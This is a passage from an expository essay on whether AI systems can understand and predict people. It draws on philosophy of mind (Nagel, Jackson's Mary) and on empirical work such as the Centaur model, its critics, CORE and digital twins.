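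The fourth premise is the most important for machines, and Nagel qualified it. Many individuals can share a point of view, so he was not claiming that each person's experience is closed to everyone else. Points of view can also be similar to different degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

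Nagel also hoped that people could develop an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts for describing an experience to those who can't have it, such as sight to a person blind from birth. He expected it to convey the structure of an experience better than its quality, and to leave something out.

### Jackson's Mary

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows everything physical about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in steps:

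1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge of human colour vision.
2. She therefore knows all the physical facts about it.
3. She lacks some knowledge about colour vision, which she gains only after her release.
4. There are therefore some facts about colour vision that she didn't know.
5. Therefore, some facts about colour vision are not physical.

Gertler (2005) notes in *The Knowledge Argument* that Jackson carefully distinguished his argument from Nagel's. Nagel left open whether experience is physical, while Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

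Daniel Dennett rejects the third step. He thinks that if Mary really knew everything physical, she could work out what colours look like, so nobody could fool her by showing her a blue banana when she first left the room. If he is right, a machine that knew enough about human brains might be able to work out what grief is like. But Mary has a human visual system, even though she hasn't used it to see colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a being with no capacity for visual experience might never learn to imagine colours from physical knowledge, even if Mary could.

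David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary gains something, but deny that she learns a fact. They think she gains abilities, such as imagining, remembering and recognising red. Earl Conee objected with the example of Martha, who can visualise any shade midway between two that she has seen. When someone tells her that cherry red lies between burgundy and fire red, she becomes able to imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like until she actually imagines it. Conee thinks Mary becomes acquainted with a quality she already knew all about.

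Many other physicalists accept the third step but reject the inference to the fourth. They think Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Suppose John is in Amsterdam and knows that John is in Amsterdam, but has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. When he realises that he is in Amsterdam, he doesn't discover a new fact about anyone's location. Mary could likewise have known the facts about seeing red before she could think about them in terms of her own experience.

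Jackson eventually rejected his own argument too. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he writes that the redness of our reds can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical nature of our world.

Whether a machine could understand people depends less on whether physicalism is true than on what Mary lacks in the room. Lewis thinks she lacks an ability, Conee thinks she lacks acquaintance with the experience, and others think she lacks a new way of thinking about a fact she already knows. So someone can believe that grief is entirely physical and still doubt that a machine could learn what grief is like from a complete description of it. Dennett's reply and Jackson's later view give more reason to think it could, but only with far more physical knowledge than anyone has.

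Having experiences might not be enough either. Martine Nida-Rümelin describes Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room but at first sees only abstract paintings and painted furniture. She now knows how blue looks, but not that the sky looks that way to other people. A machine with feelings could be in the same position. Even if one of its states were just like grief, it would still need evidence to connect that state with the widow's.

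### A system that neither ages nor dies

An engineer can back up an AI system and restore it after an accident, so the system doesn't face death as people do. On Nagel's account, how well it could grasp the fear of death would depend on how similar its own experiences were to people's. It might extrapolate from any experiences it had, as a person might use the experience of tapping a cane to imagine a bat's sonar. A system with no experiences would have nothing to extrapolate from, so it would be in a worse position than a person trying to imagine being a bat.

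But people who fear death haven't died either. Part of their fear consists of thoughts, for example about children who will grow up without them. They can put these thoughts into words, and a machine can use the words to explain why a dying father records birthday messages for the next ten years. The dread he feels is harder to convey, and Nagel's and Jackson's arguments are about this felt part of the fear.

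Being mortal isn't enough to know that dread. A healthy twenty-year-old will also die one day, and may have little idea of what the father is going through. Nagel acknowledged that even people understand each other's experiences only partially. So the fact that a machine can't die doesn't by itself mean it can't understand him. It would be one difference among many, and probably less important than having no experiences at all.

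### Whether understanding needs a living body

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his account, a brain's main job is to keep its body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating conditions such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Emotions are part of how this regulation feels, which is why they make things seem to be going well or badly.

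Seth doubts that one can separate this process from the living material that carries it out. For example, some nerve cells apparently fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. He also distinguishes simulating something from producing it. A simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and by the same reasoning a simulation of the widow's brain would produce grief only if grief were a computation. Otherwise, the simulated widow might put out two cups on the right mornings without anyone feeling a loss.

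Seth concedes that he has no conclusive argument for tying consciousness to life, and that his is a minority view. He also recognises that the rainstorm analogy doesn't settle the question, because a simulation of a computation does carry out that computation. The two sides disagree about whether grief is more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or more like arithmetic, which a simulation does perform.

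This argument is about consciousness, and Seth does not extend it to all understanding. According to Tubali's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, Seth thinks understanding can be unconscious. He suspects that current language models may handle symbols without grasping their meaning, but he thinks a model with a body, trained by interacting with the physical world, might truly understand things without experiencing anything.

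Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, makes a stronger claim for existing systems. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what it is like to have an experience, and *access consciousness*, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley believes that most human thinking and understanding needs neither, and that the rest needs only a kind of access that current AI models can replicate. The reportable states that Gurnee and colleagues found in language models may be an example of such access.

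Masley compares "understand" to "lift". Only people and animals once lifted things, but we now accept that a forklift lifts a crate. The comparison works for abilities that we can define by their results. If a program reliably works out what the widow believes and wants, even in new situations, it's hard to see what more it would need to explain her behaviour. But knowing what her grief is like isn't defined by results, and Masley doesn't claim that AI systems have experiences.

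So Seth and Masley disagree mainly about what current language models understand, not about whether understanding always requires experience. But experience could still help a system predict and explain people. Lewis's list of abilities includes predicting one's own behaviour by imagining a situation. The widow's brother can imagine what would comfort him and try it with her. A system that has never grieved has to rely on what other people have said and done, so it matters how much people's words convey.

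### What language conveys about the senses

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people with little or no vision from birth represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Someone can learn from conversation alone that orange is closer to red than to blue, or that a green banana isn't ripe. A colour scientist can learn much more. The psychologist Knut Nordby saw no colours but specialised in colour vision, which makes him a real-life counterpart of Mary before her release.

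Blind people have other senses, so these cases aren't a pure test of what language can convey. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and internal sensations correlate with visual knowledge. Language models that learn only from text are a better test because they have no senses.

Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the results with ratings by several thousand people. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. Of the 18 kinds of rating, seven, such as how exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or the body. Six were about how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five were about how much they experience it through movements of a particular part of the body.

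The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that it did:

| Kind of rating | Example | All four models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | How exciting is "flower"? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | How far do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
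| Motor | How far do you experience it through movements of your torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the successes on sensory and motor ratings came from GPT-4. (A lack of evidence for a difference doesn't prove that the model and the people agreed equally well.)

The researchers also used representational similarity analysis to compare how similar words were to one another in the models' ratings and in people's. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta tastes and looks more like noodles. The two OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on the senses than on the ratings that weren't about the body, but much less well on movement. The two Google models matched people much less well on both.

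The models that had learned from images agreed more closely with people's ratings for vision and also for touch. This suggests that information from one sense can help with another. But GPT-4 was also newer and more capable than GPT-3.5, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

Language may still be able to convey what the models missed. People seldom write about how they use their torso when they encounter a flower, so the models had little to learn from, and newer models may do better. The models were also asked how human beings would rate each word, so a good score shows that a model can predict people's answers, not that it has any idea of how a flower smells.

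The models did best on the group of ratings that includes emotion, which is the result most relevant to grief. Xu and colleagues note that emotions may also involve bodily states, which their questions didn't ask about directly. A system without a body can apparently learn from text how pleasant or upsetting most people find things. It may learn less about the tight throat and heavy limbs that come with a loss, unless people have described them often enough.

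### Inferring what a person wants

To explain what someone does, a machine has to work out what they want, which their behaviour may not reveal. If a woman in a café chooses cake over salad, she may love cake and choose well, or love salad and choose badly, and both explanations predict her choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem exactly. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour,

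π = p(R),

and has to work out both p and R. At least three explanations fit the woman in the café:

| Value of cake | Value of salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes whatever she values most |
| 0 | 1 | Takes whatever she values least |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless of what she values |

The planner in the last row works with any values, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the observer can already predict everything she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

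Scientists often deal with competing explanations by choosing the simplest one that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which treats every value as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A person with the opposite values and the opposite planner would therefore behave identically. Writing the two minus signs takes very little extra code, so the true explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple. An observer therefore can't work out whether the woman loves cake or hates it by choosing the simpler explanation.

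The simplest explanations of a person's behavior may also be unrealistic, such as that she always does exactly what she wants, or that she wants nothing. A realistic account has to include many details about her biases. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are more complex. Their proof about opposite values also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

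They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's values or rationality that observation can't supply. Davidson's interpreter made a similar assumption, that people are mostly right about what is in front of them. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes.

Asking the woman what she wants is not enough, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that made people say the opposite of what they want would fit it equally well. Quine's linguist had the same trouble when she asked whether this gavagai was the same as that one. In practice, nobody takes the perverse planner seriously, which shows how much people rely on unstated assumptions.

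### Assumptions based on human limits

Many programs that infer preferences assume that people choose better options more often, but make random mistakes. If U is the value of an option, the probability of choosing cake is

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(cake) − U(salad)])),

where β is how reliably the person follows her values. Suppose the woman chooses cake 73% of the time. Then β times the difference in value is about 1. She may like cake slightly more and choose quite reliably (a difference of 1 with β = 1), or like it much more and choose unreliably (a difference of 10 with β = 0.1). If β could be negative, she might even prefer salad. Programs usually assume that β is positive, which is a normative assumption.

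This model fails when mistakes aren't random. If the café displays the cake by the till and she grabs it whenever she is in a hurry, the program will treat every hurried lunch as further evidence that she loves cake.

A better model would account for the limits on human thought. If the woman uses her limited time well, as rational metareasoning would suggest, she should choose better when she has more of it. Suppose she takes cake on 70% of days when she has one minute for lunch, but on only 30% of days when she has twenty. If extra time improves her choices, she probably prefers salad. The same figures would fit a woman who loves cake and chooses worse the longer she thinks, but the assumption that extra time helps rules this out.

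Researchers can test part of this assumption by paying people for correct answers to puzzles, varying the time allowed and seeing what kinds of mistakes people make when they hurry. They still have to assume that people want the money and make similar mistakes outside the experiment, but both assumptions are much more plausible than the assumption that people choose what they value least.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that theories of this kind could in principle supply assumptions about planners. They doubt that this would work in practice, because it seems extremely difficult and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection applies only if researchers use evolution to determine what people value. They could instead use human limits to constrain the planner and leave the values open, as Griffiths's formula does by including a utility without specifying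 it.

A person who chooses quickly may find thinking hard or may not care about the outcome, and her choice alone won't show which. Some mistakes also have little to do with limited computation. If someone thinks for twenty minutes, chooses cake and regrets it afterwards, as Axelrod's example of sugar and fat suggests people do, more time to think won't reveal what she would rather have eaten.

Programs can infer some biases along with a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that did this for short-sighted planning and for giving too much weight to immediate rewards. In these cases, a programmer decided in advance which biases to look for. A language model instead picks up its assumptions about people in training, where nobody may have chosen or even noticed them. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) claims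 in its title that the models of the time made one such assumption. A model that made it would tend to read a hurried choice of cake as a considered preference. The claim is now two years old, so current models would have to be tested to see whether they still make this assumption.

Correcting such a bias requires deciding which choices are mistakes, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A machine that learned its assumptions from people would therefore also need a rule for whose judgement to follow, and for whether to use the judgement they gave before or after thinking about the question.

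## How well current AI systems predict and explain people

A system can predict how a group will behave and still be unable to predict what each person will do or explain why. For example, if 70% of a café's customers choose cake over salad, a program given only that figure can forecast the share of the day's orders that will be cake, but it can't identify which customers will choose salad or explain why the others choose cake.

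### False beliefs

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a *false-belief task*. For example, Ben puts his sandwich in the office fridge and goes to a meeting. While he is away, Ada moves it to her desk drawer. Where will Ben look for it first? The right answer is the fridge. Someone who says "the drawer" has confused what Ben believes with what they know. The task tests explanation because the answer depends on a belief that doesn't match the facts.

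In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that some language models could solve false-belief tasks, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that small changes to the stories made a model fail. In one standard story, a woman finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she expected chocolate. It had apparently relied on the familiar story. Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on several, but was worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something tactless. Follow-up tests suggested that it could make the inference but avoided committing to an answer.

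Those models are now old, but Ullman's method is still good. A model that answers "the fridge" for the original story, and "the drawer" when Ben watches Ada through a glass door, is less likely to be repeating a memorised answer. But the story gives every relevant fact about Ben in a few sentences, and the question has only one right answer. Predicting real people is less straightforward, so researchers have also tested models on records of what people actually chose.

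### Training a model on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers rewrote the data from 160 experiments as text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each text contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and what happened next. In a typical experiment, a participant might choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn from the results which one pays better.

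They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and kept its 70 billion weights fixed. To each layer they added a small correction,

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where X is the layer's input, W is its original table of weights, L₁ and L₂ are two narrow tables that training adjusts, and α sets the size of the correction. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million numbers. The two narrow tables, each 8 numbers wide, contain only 16,000 between them. Across the whole model, the corrections added 0.15% to the number of weights. Training rewarded the model only for predicting people's responses, not for predicting the rest of the text.

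Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Their measure of fit was the average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p(cᵢ),

where p(cᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, given everything earlier in her session. A model that gives the real choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 on that choice. With a probability of 0.5 it scores 0.69, and with 0.1 it scores 2.30, so confident mistakes are costly. Lower scores are better.

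On new participants, Centaur scored 0.44, equivalent to giving each choice participants actually made a probability of about 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the psychologists' models. Each had to use the same settings for everyone, although researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*). Centaur, however, could adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices. Its success is therefore evidence that it can predict a person's next choice, but only within one session of one task.

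### New tasks

To find out whether Centaur had learned anything more general, Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments that were not in its training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

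The first two tests are close to the training data, which included the spaceship version of the first task and games with two slot machines or more than three. Logical reasoning was a new domain, where Centaur's score is equivalent to giving each answer participants gave a probability of 19%. The problems came from a law school admission test whose questions normally have five options. If the experiment kept all five, a model that gave each option a 20% chance would have done slightly better than Centaur.

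Later results also suggest that some of what Centaur learned applies to new tasks, but they don't establish how much. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested it on Psych-201, a new collection 3.5 times the size of the original. On tasks it had not trained on, Centaur predicted people better than Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

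Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match their own reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 new experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had no training on human choices. So success with new participants is a poor guide to success with new tasks. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) splits its data more strictly, holding back 15 of 78 published studies in management and psychology for testing.

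### Whether Centaur uses the task

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the data without understanding the experiments. They took the four tasks Centaur predicted best and made three altered versions of the text. They deleted the instructions in the first, replaced them with an order to always answer "J" in the second, and deleted everything except the participant's choices in the third.

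Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones. With only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat her last choice. But it did best with the original text in every task, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

The order to answer "J" is a weak test because Centaur is meant to predict people, not to obey instructions. If a text opens with that order but then shows a participant pressing other keys, a good predictor should predict that she won't follow it. The deletions are more informative because they show that Centaur's advantage over the psychologists' models doesn't always depend on information about the task.

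Xie and Zhu (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur could beat the psychologists' models without being given any task, but it did worse than those models on some tasks when Xie and Zhu removed people's earlier choices. People do tend to repeat their choices, so a model can legitimately use that tendency to predict them, but it doesn't explain how they respond to the current problem.

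Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof", although they tested only four tasks. Centaur's creators did not answer Live Science's questions before publication. Oh and Gobet provide the most detailed response so far, with eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after they removed information:

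R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full text),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for giving each an equal chance. With two options, ln k is 0.69. If a model's score went from 0.44 to 0.48, it would keep about 84% of its advantage.

That was the average result when Oh and Gobet deleted the instructions. They then cut the instructions to a bare list of options and replaced the details of each trial with placeholders, such as "some points" for a particular reward. The models did worse than guessing, with an average R of −0.12. With only the bare list and the earlier choices, R was −0.26. On average, earlier choices were not enough, and the models also needed information about what participants had seen and what had happened to them.

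Part of this drop may occur because the model wasn't trained on sentences full of placeholders. A model that only lacked information could give every option an equal chance and score 0. To score lower, it has to assign high probabilities to wrong answers. The models Oh and Gobet tested were smaller relatives of Centaur, so Centaur itself might rely more on shortcuts. But their experiments cover many more tasks than Liu and Ding's, and their results make it unlikely that models of this kind generally ignore the task.

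Oh and Gobet also tested whether the order of the earlier trials mattered. In the odd-one-out task, each set of objects is independent of the last, and shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the models' predictions. In a second experiment, people chose between money now and more money later. Each offer depended on their previous answer, so the order should matter, and shuffling did change the predictions.

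### Predicting a choice and acting like a person

A model can predict each of a person's next choices well but behave unlike that person when it makes its own choices. Suppose a gambler plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays another 45 times. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But a simulated gambler who followed this rule would stay with the first machine forever.

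Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur for this problem by making it continue from its own choices instead of a person's. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials these rates swapped. People normally change machines a few trials after such a swap. Centaur changed only weakly, and in some runs it never did. The original Llama was worse at predicting individual choices in this task but adapted more like a learner should. The comparison data came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people, but the runs that never adapted would be odd compared with either.

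In another task, people chose between machines either once or six times. With six choices, they try the less familiar machine more often, since they have more chances to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur's own choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored in a human-like way in this task and earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8). Different patterns of choice can produce similar earnings, but the two findings about exploration conflict, and neither paper resolves the conflict.

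Centaur did seem human-like in a task closer to theory of mind. In four economic games, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial player whose moves had similar overall statistics. When Centaur took the participants' place, it predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. People had also found the human moves easier to predict. This shows that Centaur is somewhat sensitive to how people typically behave, but the task didn't require it to say what anyone believed or wanted.

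### From prediction to explanation

Several of Centaur's critics object mainly to the idea that accurate prediction amounts to a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour rather than cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be trained on any kind of behaviour, human or not. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" in Centaur's case. Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind.

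*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model lacks the most basic limits on human thought. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times and found them quite unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reports that critics found it could recall far more digits and respond much faster than people can. If Griffiths is right that people think as they do because of their limits, a model without those limits may match people's choices in familiar experiments but differ from them when the limits matter most.

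Centaur may still help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues used it on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of varying reliability had rated each product good or bad. Given the data, a language model generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert.

The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of fit that penalises extra settings, where lower is better, the score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The new rule is an explanation that a person can read and test. But it comes from one experiment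 with fewer than 100 participants, and a good fit doesn't prove that people weigh the ratings this way in their heads.

In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) started with principles instead. Their model, CORE, has six layers of memory, each of which stores only what it failed to predict. If a memory predicts 8 points from a slot machine that then pays 10, the error is 2, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises the next prediction to 9. The model also learns when to forget and how quickly to learn.

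CORE has about 450,000 weights, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. After training on 7 million choices from 137 experiments, CORE scored an average of 0.44 on new sessions, while Centaur scored 0.65. This comparison may favour CORE, because Centaur's original training covered only some of these experiments and Binz and Schulz don't say that they retrained it. CORE predicted new sessions better than a standard network of similar size in all 62 studies. That comparison is fairer because both models trained on the same choices.

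Binz and Schulz also had CORE make its own choices and checked whether these reproduced the effects reported in the original studies. An effect is a difference between averages, so this tests predictions about groups. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement. It was trained only on experiments, so it had no other information about language or social life.

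CORE reproduced only 22 effects without its hierarchy of layers, and 42 without forgetting. These results are better evidence for an explanation than accuracy alone, because they show which parts of the model produce which behaviour. But Binz and Schulz accept that CORE's computations are still not interpretable. CORE's success also shows how little information about people a system needs to predict them in simple experiments.

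### Assistants and the average person

Most people use language models that have been further trained to be helpful assistants. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that this training makes models worse at predicting human responses. Compared with the base models they came from, models trained to follow instructions were worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and models trained to reason step by step were worse by 0.14. The differences are small, but the base model predicted better in almost every comparison. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one.

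The gap was largest for experiments on language and on reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers may make models less likely to reproduce human mistakes, which would fit the earlier evidence that models predict more rational behavior than people show. But the study measured the probability a model assigned to each response in a transcript. An assistant that does badly on this measure might still describe a common human error accurately when asked.

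### One particular person

A *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular person based on information about her. Researchers need to judge its accuracy against her own consistency, because people often answer the same question differently a few weeks later. If a simulation matches 60% of her answers, and she repeats 80% of them when asked again, its score is 60/80, or 75%. A program can score well on this measure without using any information about her. If the most common answer to each question matched hers 56% of the time, a program that always gave that answer would score 70%.

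Park and colleagues (2024) used this kind of measure in a study of about 1,000 people. They interviewed each person at length, gave the transcript to a language model, and had the model answer surveys and play economic games as that person. The simulations came fairly close to people's own consistency on survey questions, but less close in the games. They were also more accurate than simulations based only on demographic details.

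Binz and colleagues found that such details hardly help models predict choices in experiments. They put a short interview before each transcript in Psych-201, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model. It was no larger in experiments with children and adults of different ages, where age is known to affect behaviour.

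One reason may be that the transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices. Once a model has seen someone take twenty gambles, her age may add little information about her attitude to risk. The result is therefore weak evidence about predicting a stranger's first choice, but stronger evidence against assuming that a model understands an individual because it can play a convincing 35-year-old nurse. Its answers in that role can match what nurses of that age say on average and still be wrong about most of them.

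### Persuasion

An AI system could be persuasive without understanding people, although people who are good at changing minds often understand the person they are talking to. A charity can send two versions of a letter to thousands of households, keep the one that raises more money, and repeat this until it has a very effective letter, without anyone knowing why it works or what any reader is like. A language model could similarly win people over with many relevant facts, patience and clear writing.

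An average change in opinion is therefore evidence about groups. To get evidence about individuals, researchers would have to compare how well arguments tailored to each person work on that person and on someone else. If the arguments worked no better on the people they were tailored to, the system's representation of each person would not be the reason it was persuasive. A test of explanation would be harder still, because the system would have to predict which argument would persuade a particular person and which would not, and explain why.

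### Whose minds are missing

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data are strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Testing Centaur on new participants can't reveal the effects of this bias, because those participants came from the same experiments. Psych-201 covers a wider range of people, with more studies of children and more comparisons between cultures, but all of them still took part in psychology experiments.

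The data also leave out much of what participants think and do. Researchers could use only experiments they could turn into text, which excludes many tasks that depend on sight, sound or movement. According to Binz and Schulz, most sessions lasted less than an hour, so a model can't learn from them how people change over weeks or months. Such data would contain little about grief, or about habits that persist after they stop being useful.

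Oh and Gobet also point out that neither collection follows the same person across experiments, a gap that matters most for predicting individuals. Researchers can use the collections to test whether a model can predict a woman's next choice between slot machines from her earlier ones, but not whether those choices help it predict how she treats a friend.
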